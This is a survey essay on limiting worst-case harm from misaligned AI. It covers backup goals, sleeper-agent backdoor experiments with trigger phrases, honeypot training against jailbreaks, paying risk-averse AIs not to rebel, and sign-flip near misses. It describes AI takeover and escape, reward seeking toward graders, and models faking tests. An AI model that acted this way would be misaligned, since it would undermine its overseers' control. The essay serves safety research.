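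The 60% is an average, and the expected value also depends on which failures the test catches. Suppose that two-thirds of the failures are mild, worth −40 each, and a third are severe, worth −220. The average is still −100. A test that catches 90% of the mild failures and none of the severe ones still catches 60% overall, but the expected value falls from 20.2 to 9.4. The risk of a severe failure is unchanged, so the backup would not help someone who wanted it to prevent the worst outcomes.

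The test is quite likely to fail when *U*₁ does, because whatever leads designers to get *U*₁ badly wrong may also distort their test. If they have a mistaken idea of which minds can suffer, they'll probably build it into both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue more generally that layered safeguards protect people only to the extent that the layers do not fail together. A test written by a different team, from different assumptions, would be more useful than a more sensitive one written by the same people.

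The example also quantifies the worry that a safety net would make developers less cautious. With the 60% test in place, the expected value is 47.25 − 90.25*p*, where *p* is the chance that the main goal fails. It drops back to 5 when *p* reaches about 0.47. The safety net therefore still helps if it makes people somewhat less careful, but not if failures become more common by 50% or a little more.

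Changing one number shows why Gloor worried about getting people to agree on the criteria. Suppose a second person cares only about suffering, so they give no credit for the good in a success and score it at 0, but they agree with the designers about the other two values. This person expects −30 without a backup, about −13 with the 60% test, and −5 if the AI always uses the backup. They would want a test that triggers the backup at the slightest doubt, or no main goal at all. For the designers, always using the backup is worse than having no backup. This person and the designers can therefore agree that a backup is worth having and still disagree about when it should take over.

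The natural compromise would be a narrow test that checks only for outcomes almost everyone rejects, such as the creation of huge numbers of miserable beings, and allows futures that some people find merely disappointing. It would rarely trigger the backup goal by mistake, but it would miss failures not on its list.

### Why the backup should be modest

A backup goal takes over after its designers have got the main goal wrong, so it helps to choose a modest one, which leaves fewer details to get wrong. A modest goal also gives the AI fewer reasons to seize resources, although which modest goals are safest depends on much more than how modest they are.

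Baumann adds that *U*₂ could be risk-averse, so that the AI would rather compromise with other agents than fight them. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an AI can get 40 planets by agreement or start a war that gives it a 60% chance of 100 planets and otherwise none. If it values each planet equally, war is worth 60 and the agreement 40, so it fights. If its utility is the square root of the number of planets, the agreement is worth about 6.3 and war 6, so it settles. Baumann concedes in a footnote that such an agent might not do the best it could for what people care about.

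Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes the same property without the trigger, by training AIs from the start to value extra resources less the more they have. Thornley and MacAskill argue that an aligned AI would stay useful, while a misaligned one would often choose a likely but modest payment over a small chance of successful rebellion, so people could pay it not to rebel. Nobody would have to detect the failure, because the AI would already be cautious when it happened.

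According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a 2026 study that trained the small model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously, training is difficult because developers can only use low-stakes gambles, while safety depends on how the AI behaves when the stakes are astronomically high. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* argued that an attempted takeover gives people strong evidence that something is wrong, while a cautious AI that quietly accepts payment gives them weaker evidence. The commenter still thought that people should prefer risk-averse AIs if they could choose. A backup goal, by contrast, gives designers evidence that the main goal has failed, provided they can see the AI switch to it.

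### Plan B: changing how a model misbehaves

Today's language models have no utility function that someone could add a clause to. In *Plan B*, a talk about work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stastny (2025) asked instead whether training that fails to stop a misaligned model's misbehaviour could still make it milder.

Stastny acknowledged at the start the obvious objection that anyone who can influence a misaligned model that much might as well align it, but offered some reasons why partial influence might be easier. Suppose a model behaves well in training only because it hopes to pursue some hidden goal later. Almost any hidden goal would motivate the same good behaviour, so training does little to determine which one the model has, and a small intervention might change it. The parts of the model that produce the good behaviour probably also overlap with the parts that would produce bad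 behaviour, so training on one may alter the other. The experiments were partly meant to test these intuitions.

The method follows the earlier "sleeper agents" experiments, in which researchers trained a model to behave normally unless a trigger phrase appeared, and to do something unwanted when it did. Ordinary safety training, which never includes the trigger, mostly leaves the hidden behaviour in place.

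Stastny first trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" when it saw a trigger, then trained it without the trigger to answer every request in lower case. Many of the people Stastny consulted expected the second stage to have no effect on the meowing. In one version, the model kept its hidden behaviour completely, but about half of the meows were in lower case, although it had never produced them that way in the first stage. In other versions, much of the hidden behaviour disappeared, which was a problem for a study of how to change it. The model also wrote everything else in lower case, so the second stage affected ordinary users too.

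The main experiment used three open models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small (about 22 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 32B. Each training stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples. In the first stage, the models learned to help with harmful requests when they saw the trigger and to refuse otherwise. In the second, which left the trigger out, they learned from pairs of answers which one to prefer. For harmful requests, they learned to prefer:

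- refusing over giving a helpful answer
- refusing over giving a useless answer
- giving a useless answer over giving a helpful one

They also practised answering harmless requests helpfully, so that they would not become useless or start refusing everything. Another language model then scored how much real help the answers gave someone with bad intentions.

After the first stage, the triggered answers scored around 7.5 out of 10, although Stastny noted that the information was not very good because the models were small. The standard approach, training only for refusal, barely changed the scores. Plan B training greatly reduced the number of highly harmful answers in all three models, though some remained. It also helped against several known ways of getting around a model's refusals without a planted trigger. The models' scores fell only slightly on MMLU-Pro and MT-Bench, which test general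 knowledge and conversation.

A simpler explanation was that any unusual training would have disrupted the hidden behaviour. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a control in which the less preferred alternative to a harmful answer was a refusal in German. Stastny's team expected the control to work for an uninteresting reason, because training a model to produce very surprising text changes it broadly. It did damage the hidden behaviour. The team's refusals had all been the same stock sentence, which made the German ones even more surprising. When the team replaced that sentence with varied refusals written by Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the control weakened and Plan B outperformed it.

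As a side effect, the models refused less. Preference training also teaches a model to produce the preferred answer, which in some pairs was a useless attempt to comply. Stastny reported that the extra compliance was almost never useful to anyone, but wanted a developer to test this thoroughly before adopting the method. The team did not compare Plan B with standard techniques for removing planted behaviour or try planting the behaviour again afterwards.

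Audience members questioned whether this was a backup at all. If the training worked perfectly, the model would never give a usable harmful answer, and the method would be an ordinary alignment technique. Stastny had some sympathy for that view, but suggested that the model still recognises the trigger and tries to answer, and that training has changed only what it produces when it complies. The results give this some support. The refusal-based controls worked mainly by making the models refuse more often when triggered, whereas Plan B left the refusal rate roughly unchanged and made the answers less useful.

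The difference matters a good deal for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, even though it hardly matters to a person who receives a useless answer. If a model still means to help with a harmful request but has learned a poor idea of what helping involves, there is no reason to expect restraint in a situation unlike its training. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), an article by Lukas Finnveden that Stastny recommended, suggests that traits such as a lack of spite may be easier to instil than corrigibility, so developers could succeed at the first while failing at the second. It also raises the worry that fine-tuning would have to carry over to strange situations in which people had lost control, and nobody can train a model on examples of those.

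Teaching a model to mislead people on purpose, even people with bad intentions, carries a further risk. According to the *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, the institute's experiments have since focused on how models acquire undesirable personas, including through emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious more generally. The two general tests that Stastny used would not detect whether a model had become less honest.

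### Answers that only look harmful

Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, developed a similar idea for models under deliberate attack. They observed that a model whose defences have failed is more likely to give a correct, usable harmful answer than nonsense, and they wanted to make nonsense the more likely output.

The researchers wrote 5,000 "honeypots", which are misleading or nonsensical answers to harmful requests. These are unrelated to the honeypots used as bait in tripwires. For example, a request for help with hate mail gets instructions to fold the letter into a paper aeroplane and whisper the target's name to it. During training, the model learns to avoid both honeypots and genuinely harmful answers, and an extra term makes it slightly favour honeypots over harmful answers in case the avoidance fails. The term can be added to existing defences.

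*Training with Honeypots* reports tests on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 14B. On Qwen 3 8B, attacks succeeded slightly less often, and human readers found the answers that got through less practical and often nonsensical. According to the abstract, successful attacks became less common and the remaining answers less useful on average across models, while performance on normal tasks held up. So the technique, unlike Plan B, did not weaken the models' refusals, at least in these tests, probably because it also trained them to avoid the honeypots.

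Like Plan B, this approach needs no test at the moment of failure. The model already has a preference for the milder failure, so there is no trigger that could misfire or that the model could manipulate. But developers must know in advance which kinds of failure to prepare for and what a milder version of each looks like. This is easy enough for dangerous instructions and very hard for the behaviour of an AI that has taken over.

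Pandey and colleagues also ran into a version of the trigger problem in their measurements. Four automated judges all rated the paper-aeroplane answer harmful, but a person rated it harmless. The fast judges were inaccurate, and the large ones were accurate but too slow. A developer who relied on the fast ones would think a model was failing badly when it was failing gracefully, and a backup goal that used one of them as its *T* would often take over for no reason.

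OpenAI has brought graded responses into its products, though with a different aim. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on whether the model's answer is safe, rather than on a choice between refusing and complying. When a request could serve good or bad ends, the model gives what help it safely can, with cautions and safer alternatives. In OpenAI's comparison, a GPT-5 reasoning model trained this way was safer than its predecessor o3 in every category, and more helpful when its answers were safe. The middle option is an honest partial answer, which avoids the worry about teaching models to mislead. But this approach assumes that the model is trying to follow its training, and backup goals are for cases in which it is not.

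## Choosing goals that would make an escaped AI less harmful

Backup goals suit developers who already worry about safety. For those who don't, Gloor proposed harmless test goals, which he called dummy goals. He wanted a dummy goal to have three properties:

- It is easy to program.
- It is interesting, in the sense that researchers can easily set problems for an AI with this goal and so track its progress towards general intelligence.
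- It leads to a decent outcome in the unlikely case of a hard takeoff, a very fast jump to superintelligence.

Gloor gave no example, and it is hard to think of one. "Prove as many theorems as possible" has the first two properties, because a computer can check proofs and there are always more theorems. But an escaped AI with that goal would try to get as much computing power as it could. "Win this game of chess" gives an AI less to do after an escape, but a program can win at chess without general intelligence, so researchers would learn little from it.

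Baumann discussed the same idea as "benign test environments" in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* and thought the key requirement was an environment complex enough to test an advanced AI. A test of general ability has to reward long-range planning, gathering information and coping with other agents, and these abilities would make the AI dangerous outside the test. Gloor expected an uncontrolled AI to cause suffering through its workers and simulations, and a harmless final goal does little to prevent that. The designers of a dummy goal therefore have to predict what the AI would build while pursuing it, which is much harder than checking that the goal itself is harmless.

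Baumann also suggested setting up tests so that an unsafe AI would not model other minds, "assuming that's even possible". Detailed models of minds might themselves suffer, and an AI needs to predict its victims to extort anything from them. The restriction looks workable for a system that solves physics puzzles, but much less so for today's language models, which learn from human writing and so learn to predict people from the start. It might also fail after an escape, since an AI trying to stay on has a reason to predict the people who could switch it off, whatever its tests required.

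### Why an easily satisfied AI might be worse

If the harm comes from side projects, a good dummy goal would leave the AI few resources for them, an idea Gloor took from the researcher Carl Shulman. A paperclip maximiser could turn any planet it uses for simulations into paperclips instead, so it runs only the simulations that help it make more paperclips overall. A "paperclip protector" cares only that one particular paperclip survives. Guarding it takes few resources, so the AI can use the rest for anything that might make the paperclip slightly safer, such as simulating evolution to learn what hostile aliens might be like.

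Suppose that the two AIs control the same resources, and that spending more on research and simulation lowers the chance of losing everything.

| Share spent on research and simulation | Chance of losing everything | Maximiser's expected paperclips (out of 100) | Protector's chance of keeping its paperclip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 97.9 | 98% |
| 1% | 1% | 98.0 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 89.6 | 99.5% |
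| 90% | 0.4% | 10.0 | 99.6% |

The maximiser stops at 1%, but the protector goes to 90% to gain a tenth of a percentage point, because it has no other use for the resources. It therefore runs 90 times as much computation.

The result depends on the protector caring about even tiny gains in safety. One that was content with 99% safety would stop where the maximiser does. The protector might also get more safety from thicker walls, which can't suffer, than from simulations. The example also ignores the minds that a maximiser might need to run its factories. If a tenth of the maximiser's production effort went into worker programs that suffered as much as the simulated creatures, the protector would be about eight times as bad as the maximiser, instead of 90 times.

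Gloor noted that a protector might also bargain with a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser could offer to help guard the protector's paperclip in return for most of the protector's planets, which would then become paperclips instead of computers. This requires a second powerful agent with an expansive goal, so it does not help if a single AI is in control.

Taken at face value, the argument implies that the safest dummy goal for an AI that has escaped would be a greedy one that fills space with something inert, such as paperclips. An AI with that goal would still kill everyone, and it would have more reason to try to escape than one with a modest goal. Dummy goals are meant to limit harm after an escape, but the choice of goal may also affect how likely an escape is.

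### Which kinds of AI to make safe first

Gloor's interest in making reinforcement learning safe came from the same argument about spare resources. Unlike AI designs with goals about the state of the world, a pure reinforcement learner may care only about its own reward signal, and could tamper with the signal to keep it at the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. A foolish wireheader would do this at once and then sit still, but in Gloor's account a clever one might wait until it had taken over and nobody could interrupt it. He cites Bostrom's point that it would still want to colonise other galaxies for protection and research, and to keep its options open. With its reward already at the maximum, it would have almost no other use for its resources, and so would behave like a paperclip protector.

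The case for working on these agents first therefore holds only if the opportunity-cost argument does. Safety work for a world where digital copies of human brains come first does not depend on that argument, because the danger there is near misses. Gloor doubted that this work was urgent because he expected such a world to take longer to arrive. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, not emulated brains.

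Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning after first training models on text, and some of the results resemble Gloor's worry on a small scale. Researchers at OpenAI measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what a grader will reward. In one test, they asked a model from late in a capabilities-focused training run for a random odd number. The prompt included an apparently stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. This is far from seizing galaxies to protect a reward signal, but the model did put a supposed score ahead of the person's request.

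### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill want AIs that are easy to satisfy so that people could offer them enough to prevent a takeover attempt. They imagine a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it from trying. The AI would probably not believe such an offer, and if it did receive that much, it might soon be able to take the rest.

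Their remedy is to train AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion. The AI's utility is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*)

where *w* is its wealth in dollars and *α* sets how cautious it is. Utility rises quickly at first and never passes 1, so a very large fortune is hardly better than a modest one. Thornley and MacAskill use an *α* of 0.01 as their example. Rebelling gives the AI a 50% chance of a fortune and otherwise nothing, which is worth 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will really pay it *x* dollars for cooperating, the deal is worth 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)), and this exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches $394. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is about ten cents a day. An AI that put the chance of payment at 60% would settle for about $180.

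Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying the AI far more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may deserve it. They also limit how cautious the AI should be, because one with a much higher *α* would rather steal $10 with near certainty than accept a less certain chance of earning $394 honestly. With a much lower *α* of 0.000001, the AI's cooperation would cost $3.94 million, which they still consider affordable for a very capable worker.

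No payment works if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs, and hope that earlier, weaker ones will help align them. They also warn against giving this kind of caution to an AI whose only goal is human welfare. It might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent it.

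### Two arguments about the same AI

An AI with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function is very nearly a paperclip protector. Once it has a few thousand dollars, the rest of the universe is worth almost nothing to it, so it would use whole galaxies for tiny improvements in its security. If Shulman's argument is right, this is about the worst kind of AI to have in charge of everything. His argument also implies that diminishing utility makes an AI more likely to use up the world's resources just to be sure that it has finished its task, because an AI that places little value on its leftover resources has little reason to save them. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested, on the contrary, that diminishing utility is necessary to prevent this.

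Gloor assumes that the AI has won and compares what different winners would do. Thornley and MacAskill try to make the AI less likely to rebel, assuming that it is unsure of winning, that people keep their promises and that the AI believes them. The expected suffering from a takeover is its probability multiplied by the suffering that follows. Someone who accepted the invented numbers above would therefore prefer the easily satisfied AI only if it took over less than a ninetieth as often. If suffering factory workers are included, the threshold is an eighth.

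A drop of that size is possible, since an AI that accepts the deal does not attempt a takeover. But the deal fails when the AI is almost certain of winning, so payment would mainly prevent rebellions that had a fair chance of failing anyway. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* concluded that developers might want AIs to seek risk, since humanity could gain from takeover attempts that are very unlikely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the weaker AIs could do a lot of useful safety work for their wages and reveal any misaligned goals, which might prevent the stronger AI from being misaligned.

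Thornley and MacAskill's argument seems more promising, mainly because the opportunity-cost argument needs several more things to be true. The protector has to keep pursuing tiny gains in safety, it has to do so through computation, and the computation has to contain minds that suffer. Thornley and MacAskill's argument can fail too, but people can test parts of it now. The comparison is incomplete for someone concerned only with suffering, because people stay in control when an AI accepts payment, and Tomasik could not establish that a future under human control would contain less suffering.

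### Can training make a model cautious?

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues measured how far caution learned from small gambles carries over to astronomical ones. One option, labelled "Cooperate", gave the model a good chance of a modest payment. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose it about 2% of the time at the highest stakes. Afterwards the rates were:

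| Method | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
| --- | --- |
| No training | about 2% |
| Steering the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked answers, with or without questions that had tied best options | about 70% |

The learned caution carried over, at least partly, across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues still do not consider it reliable enough to be a failsafe. Even the best models passed up the safe option in about three out of ten choices, and an AI that runs for years may have many chances to rebel. The models were also choosing between written descriptions of gambles, with no real consequences for themselves.

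A second group, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), tried to teach caution as a character trait in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote first-person descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put a description in the prompt of a copy of the model, then trained the model to answer as that copy did, without the description. The training questions were open-ended and never used the benchmark's format.

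The method's results varied by model. The two Gemma models came close to matching their teachers on the standard benchmark, while the two Qwen models improved early and then stalled. This pattern reversed on reworded versions of the decisions, such as ones that required a tool call or replaced the numerical probabilities with words like "likely". The best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the benchmark, while on Gemma the direct methods did at least as well. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets. Describing what the model is like worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and worked examples usually made the results worse.

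The training's one consistent side effect was that all four models became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a later one. That could interfere with the proposal, because Thornley and MacAskill want to postpone payment for work that people can't yet check, such as alignment research. They calculate that, at a discount rate of 10%, the $394 would have to be about $633 if payment came five years later, and a more impatient AI would demand more.

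Ordinary models already show some caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that leading models also become more cautious as the stakes rise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a small gamble's average value to get a certain payoff, and about 15% when that value was $10 million. The smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale.

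The direction is encouraging, but the model's risk aversion is far below the target. A 15% discount means the model would accept about $8.5 million for certain instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI would accept $70 for certain instead of a coin toss for $20 million.

### Giving reward-seekers what they want

A related policy applies mainly to the reward-driven systems that worried Gloor. Mallen (2026), in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, argues that developers should grant an AI's wishes when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous. An AI that wants a high score for its current task is very easy to satisfy, and once it has the score, it gains little by hiding flaws in its work or escaping. Mallen compares this to how stable societies try to make sure people can eat, because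 most people will steal if they otherwise can't.

Mallen concedes that an AI vastly more powerful than humanity would still be likely to take control. Satisfying some of an AI's wishes could also let worse ones take over. In Mallen's simplified example, an AI is 90% driven by wishes that are easy to satisfy and 10% by ambitious, misaligned ones. Once developers grant the easy wishes, the ambitious ones direct nearly everything it does, though it would remain unusually afraid of getting caught.

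Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) goes further and proposes deliberately giving the model an easily satisfied wish. Training scores are often flawed, so models learn to reward hack, which means getting high scores without doing the task as intended. That habit can develop into general malice or power-seeking. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, would first give the model a harmless wish to score well on its current task, in the hope that flawed training would strengthen this wish and not something more dangerous. The name comes from the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Once the model is in use, its developers would truthfully tell it that it will get full marks whatever it does, so that its other motives guide its behaviour.

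This is the closest modern relative of a dummy goal, and it has two advantages over the original. It needs no special test environment, and the goal is already close to what reinforcement learning tends to produce, which gives some reason to think that training would preserve it. Redwood notes that the planted goal might crowd out the model's good motives or encourage more reward hacking during training, and that the model might work less hard once it was satisfied. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports first experiments in which the method reduced reward hacking in deployment, even when training had reinforced it. These experiments concern cheating on tasks and don't address Gloor's question of what a contented AI would do with a galaxy.

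### Traits worth having in a misaligned AI

Finnveden asked in 2024 which traits people should hope for if misaligned AIs seize power. One was diminishing returns to resources, which would help AIs reach agreements with other powerful agents. Finnveden also wanted AIs to lack spite and to have some concern for what humans want. Acting on that concern could take very few of the resources within reach, because the solar system is a negligible fraction of them. An AI that cared even slightly might therefore leave humans a small utopia and use the rest for itself.

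Another candidate was a decision theory that favours cooperation. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and so may cooperate with distant agents it will never meet. This may not combine well with caution, because an agent that sees its choice as evidence about thousands of copies, each facing a separate gamble, may reason that the copies' luck will average out and so move back towards risk neutrality. Dhoot and colleagues found that their training slightly reduced agreement with evidential decision theory in all four models, which they considered an advantage of the training. Thornley and MacAskill argue that their particular utility function avoids this averaging problem, because an agent that has it and rejects each independent gamble separately will also reject the whole set. But real models will only approximate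 that function.

Finnveden's fallback method was to train several models under different conditions, test them all for the desired traits and deploy the best. Fine-tuning one model until it passes may add only a shallow fix for the cases people can test, whereas differences that come from the whole training process may go deeper. Finnveden called the fallback a "hail-mary effort" because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake the answers.

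Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk spent longer on spite. In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defined an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants, as an end in itself, to stop others from getting what they want. This includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. A spiteful AI would find war less bad, because it would count the other side's losses as gains, and it could harm others even when it had nothing else to gain. Unlike the argument about spare resources, this one doesn't depend on whether worker programs or simulations suffer, because the AI would be trying to do harm.

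Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite:

- A reputation for spite pays off, because others give in to an agent that seems willing to bear heavy losses.
- Harming others is a shortcut to a high score, as when developers keep whichever agent beats the rest.
- The model copies vengeful people.
- A useful habit, such as punishing cheats, spreads to situations where it serves no purpose.

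Agents can learn to punish harshly without anyone noticing. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so the punishment never happens during training, and training does nothing to make it less harsh.

The suggested remedies are fairly simple. Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, filter vengeful examples out of the data, and search for situations that provoke spite. They would still need a way to tell spite from justified punishment, since an AI that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit. Macé and colleagues considered whether a less spiteful AI with good values might get worse deals from ruthless rivals. They expected this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how the AI was trained and worse deals would not matter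 if the AI turned out to be misaligned.

It is harder to tell whether any of this would affect an AI that did not act as its developers intended. If motives from early in training become final goals, developers have to predict both which motives they are creating and what goals these will become. If early motives do not last, a less spiteful scoring rule helps only if the AI adopts the rule as its goal and doesn't merely pretend to. Macé and colleagues were not confident that influencing such an AI would be possible, and they reported no experiments. They continued to put some effort into reducing spite partly because a few of the measures might require few resources and be easy to persuade developers to adopt.

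## Near misses and keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes

Even without spite, an AI might fill the universe with misery because its developers nearly succeeded in aligning it, as with the "miserable creatures" that Gloor described in 2016. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose goal is about people has a direct reason to create them, and it would repeat any error in its idea of a good life wherever it went.

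Tomasik developed the idea of a near miss in a 2018 essay on slightly misaligned AI, on the website Reducing Suffering. He uses the term for an attempt that falls just short of success and does great harm as a result. This is almost the reverse of its meaning in accident prevention, where a near miss is an incident that could easily have hurt somebody but didn't.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

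In "SignFlip", one of the essay's two examples, an AI contains a perfect copy of humanity's utility function, *V*, and its makers tell it to maximise *V*, but an error turns *V* into −*V*. Maximising −*V* means minimising *V*, so the AI creates the worst universe it can by human standards. In the usual story, a cosmic ray hits the computer's memory and changes the sign. Error-correcting memory could prevent that. Tomasik was slightly more worried about human mistakes, having lost a minus sign in college physics problems that were otherwise right. Developers could guard against such mistakes too, for example by having independent teams write the goal separately.

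Tomasik's real-life example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. An aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff whether a security warning about Podesta's Gmail account was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The reply led the aide to the hackers' link. Either a correct answer or complete gibberish would have prevented this.

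In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The resulting creatures have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expected this scenario to produce much less suffering than SignFlip for the same resources, because the AI isn't trying to produce it. He also considered MisconfiguredMinds slightly more realistic, though still too simple.

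### When better values make the outcome worse

If the sign of *V* flips, a more accurate *V* produces a worse universe. Suppose somebody persuades humanity that insects matter morally, and *V* comes to include them. An AI that minimises *V* would then have a reason to torment astronomical numbers of insects.

Concern for animals could also backfire in MisconfiguredMinds. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human. By their standards, an AI that filled space with slightly broken cow minds would cause more suffering than one that filled it with slightly broken human minds.

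Tomasik also did a rough calculation for people who want to minimise something that is already rare. Suppose an average future contains one millionth of the suffering that an AI could create if it tried. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a sign flip would add nearly all the rest. If the chance of a sign flip is greater than one in a million, giving the AI values that oppose suffering does more harm than good on average. This is hardly a concern for someone who wants more happiness, because happiness is also rare and a sign flip could remove only a little of it.

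Tomasik called this calculation simplistic and thought concern for suffering was probably still good, at least among people who study such questions. He was less sure about writing that concern explicitly into an AI's goal. The calculation is also a poor guide to the effect of any one campaign, because it compares a world where values oppose suffering with one where they don't, and almost everyone already dislikes pain. Tomasik noted that classical and negative utilitarianism have the same worst outcome, so converting people from one to the other wouldn't change what an inverted AI did.

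### Are near misses worse overall?

Tomasik doubted that near misses were worse on average than AIs with entirely alien goals. A slightly flawed AI might understand human values well enough to avoid causing the most extreme agony, such as creatures being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate such scenes whenever they were useful. The flawed AI might also have such a distorted idea of sentience that it created few minds able to suffer, perhaps fewer than an AI under human control.

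The case for worrying about near misses therefore depends mostly on rare and extreme ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncontrolled AI causes 100 units of suffering and an ordinary near miss causes 50. If one near miss in a thousand is a sign flip that causes a million units, the average near miss causes about 1,050, more than ten times as much as the uncontrolled AI, even though nearly every near miss is milder. If sign flips are a thousand times rarer, the average is about 51, roughly half as much as the uncontrolled AI. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely sign flips are, and Tomasik had no firm opinion on the comparison.

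### Yudkowsky's principle

Yudkowsky had already described the sign-flip problem in 2017 in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, though his concern was alignment with human values in general rather than suffering in particular. He defined a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposed that the design of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more) should be far from any design that carries such a risk. Two designs are close in this sense if a simple error can turn one into the other.

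An AGI that maximises humanity's true utility function violates the principle of keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes, because it is one sign error away from an AGI that minimises that function. A precise description of what people most fear would also show an extortionist what to threaten. Yudkowsky considered adding a harmless decoy, similar to a surrogate goal, for the AI to pursue if its utility function were inverted, but he expected the AI to remove it.

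He didn't think developers could keep AI designs as far from extinction as from the worst outcomes. Any AGI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if somebody removed its internal limits, so useful designs are always close to deadly ones. Developers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. People already accept this in ordinary engineering, where a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34.

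Yudkowsky thought that many more AI designs would kill us than would lead to fates worse than death. Most simple goals would make an AI rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us". To produce something worse, it would have to aim for a specific terrible outcome. Developers can avoid these rare designs and any close to them. He thought the extra distance was worthwhile even for careful developers, because mistakes tend to lead to nearby designs and the outcomes are bad enough to justify removing very small risks.

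FRI's writers would disagree with the word "merely". Gloor and Tomasik thought that an AI with an ordinary alien goal might create vast suffering through its workers and simulations. If they were right, many simple goals would lead to something worse than a universe of inert paperclips, and such outcomes would not be a small target. Yudkowsky's principle deals with AIs that aim at misery, or whose goals a simple error could turn toward it. It offers much less protection against misery as a by-product.

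### An AI that never learns the worst

Yudkowsky's remedy was to build early AGIs for limited tasks and never give them a complete description of human values, especially of the things people consider worse than death. Such an AI would avoid all large effects that its operators had not approved, so it would avoid terrible effects without needing a list of them. If its goal changed sign, the new goal would lack the information needed to pick out anything worse than paperclips.

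This rules out the popular idea of having early AGIs work out what people value and then pursue it. An instruction that identifies all of *V* also identifies its lowest point. In 2016, Gloor had asked whether a written-out goal was more likely to go badly wrong than an instruction to work out what people want. Yudkowsky's argument implies that both could be affected by sign errors.

He thought an AI could perhaps learn safely from examples if the people labelling them gave death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". The AI would then learn to avoid all of these outcomes without learning which were worst.

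The remedy would probably also help with MisconfiguredMinds, since nobody would have asked the AI to populate galaxies. But it only covers early systems. People who eventually want an AI to build a flourishing civilisation will have to tell it more about what they value, which brings back the risk of a near miss.

Two readers raised objections in the Arbital comments on *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which Yudkowsky wrote for that website. One could not see how an AI would learn what people value without learning just as much about what they dislike. The reader argued that the AI has to compare eating a cheeseburger with not eating it to find out whether someone values it, and has to compare being free of pain with being in pain for the same reason. The reader asked whether the AI would not produce this information, whether it would produce it but not be allowed to store it, or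 whether the problem was still open.

The shared label partly answers this objection, because the AI can still rank outcomes that are better than death and lacks only the ranking below that point. But a capable AI could probably extend the pattern. If it knows that a broken leg is worse than a bruise, and severe burns worse than a broken leg, it doesn't need a label to guess what people think of torture. The important question is whether its goal uses that knowledge. Tomasik similarly argued that after a sign flip, a superintelligent AI would surely come to understand what its makers had meant, but might not care. Yudkowsky accepted that even with the shared label, a simple error might still connect the AI's goal to the full *V*.

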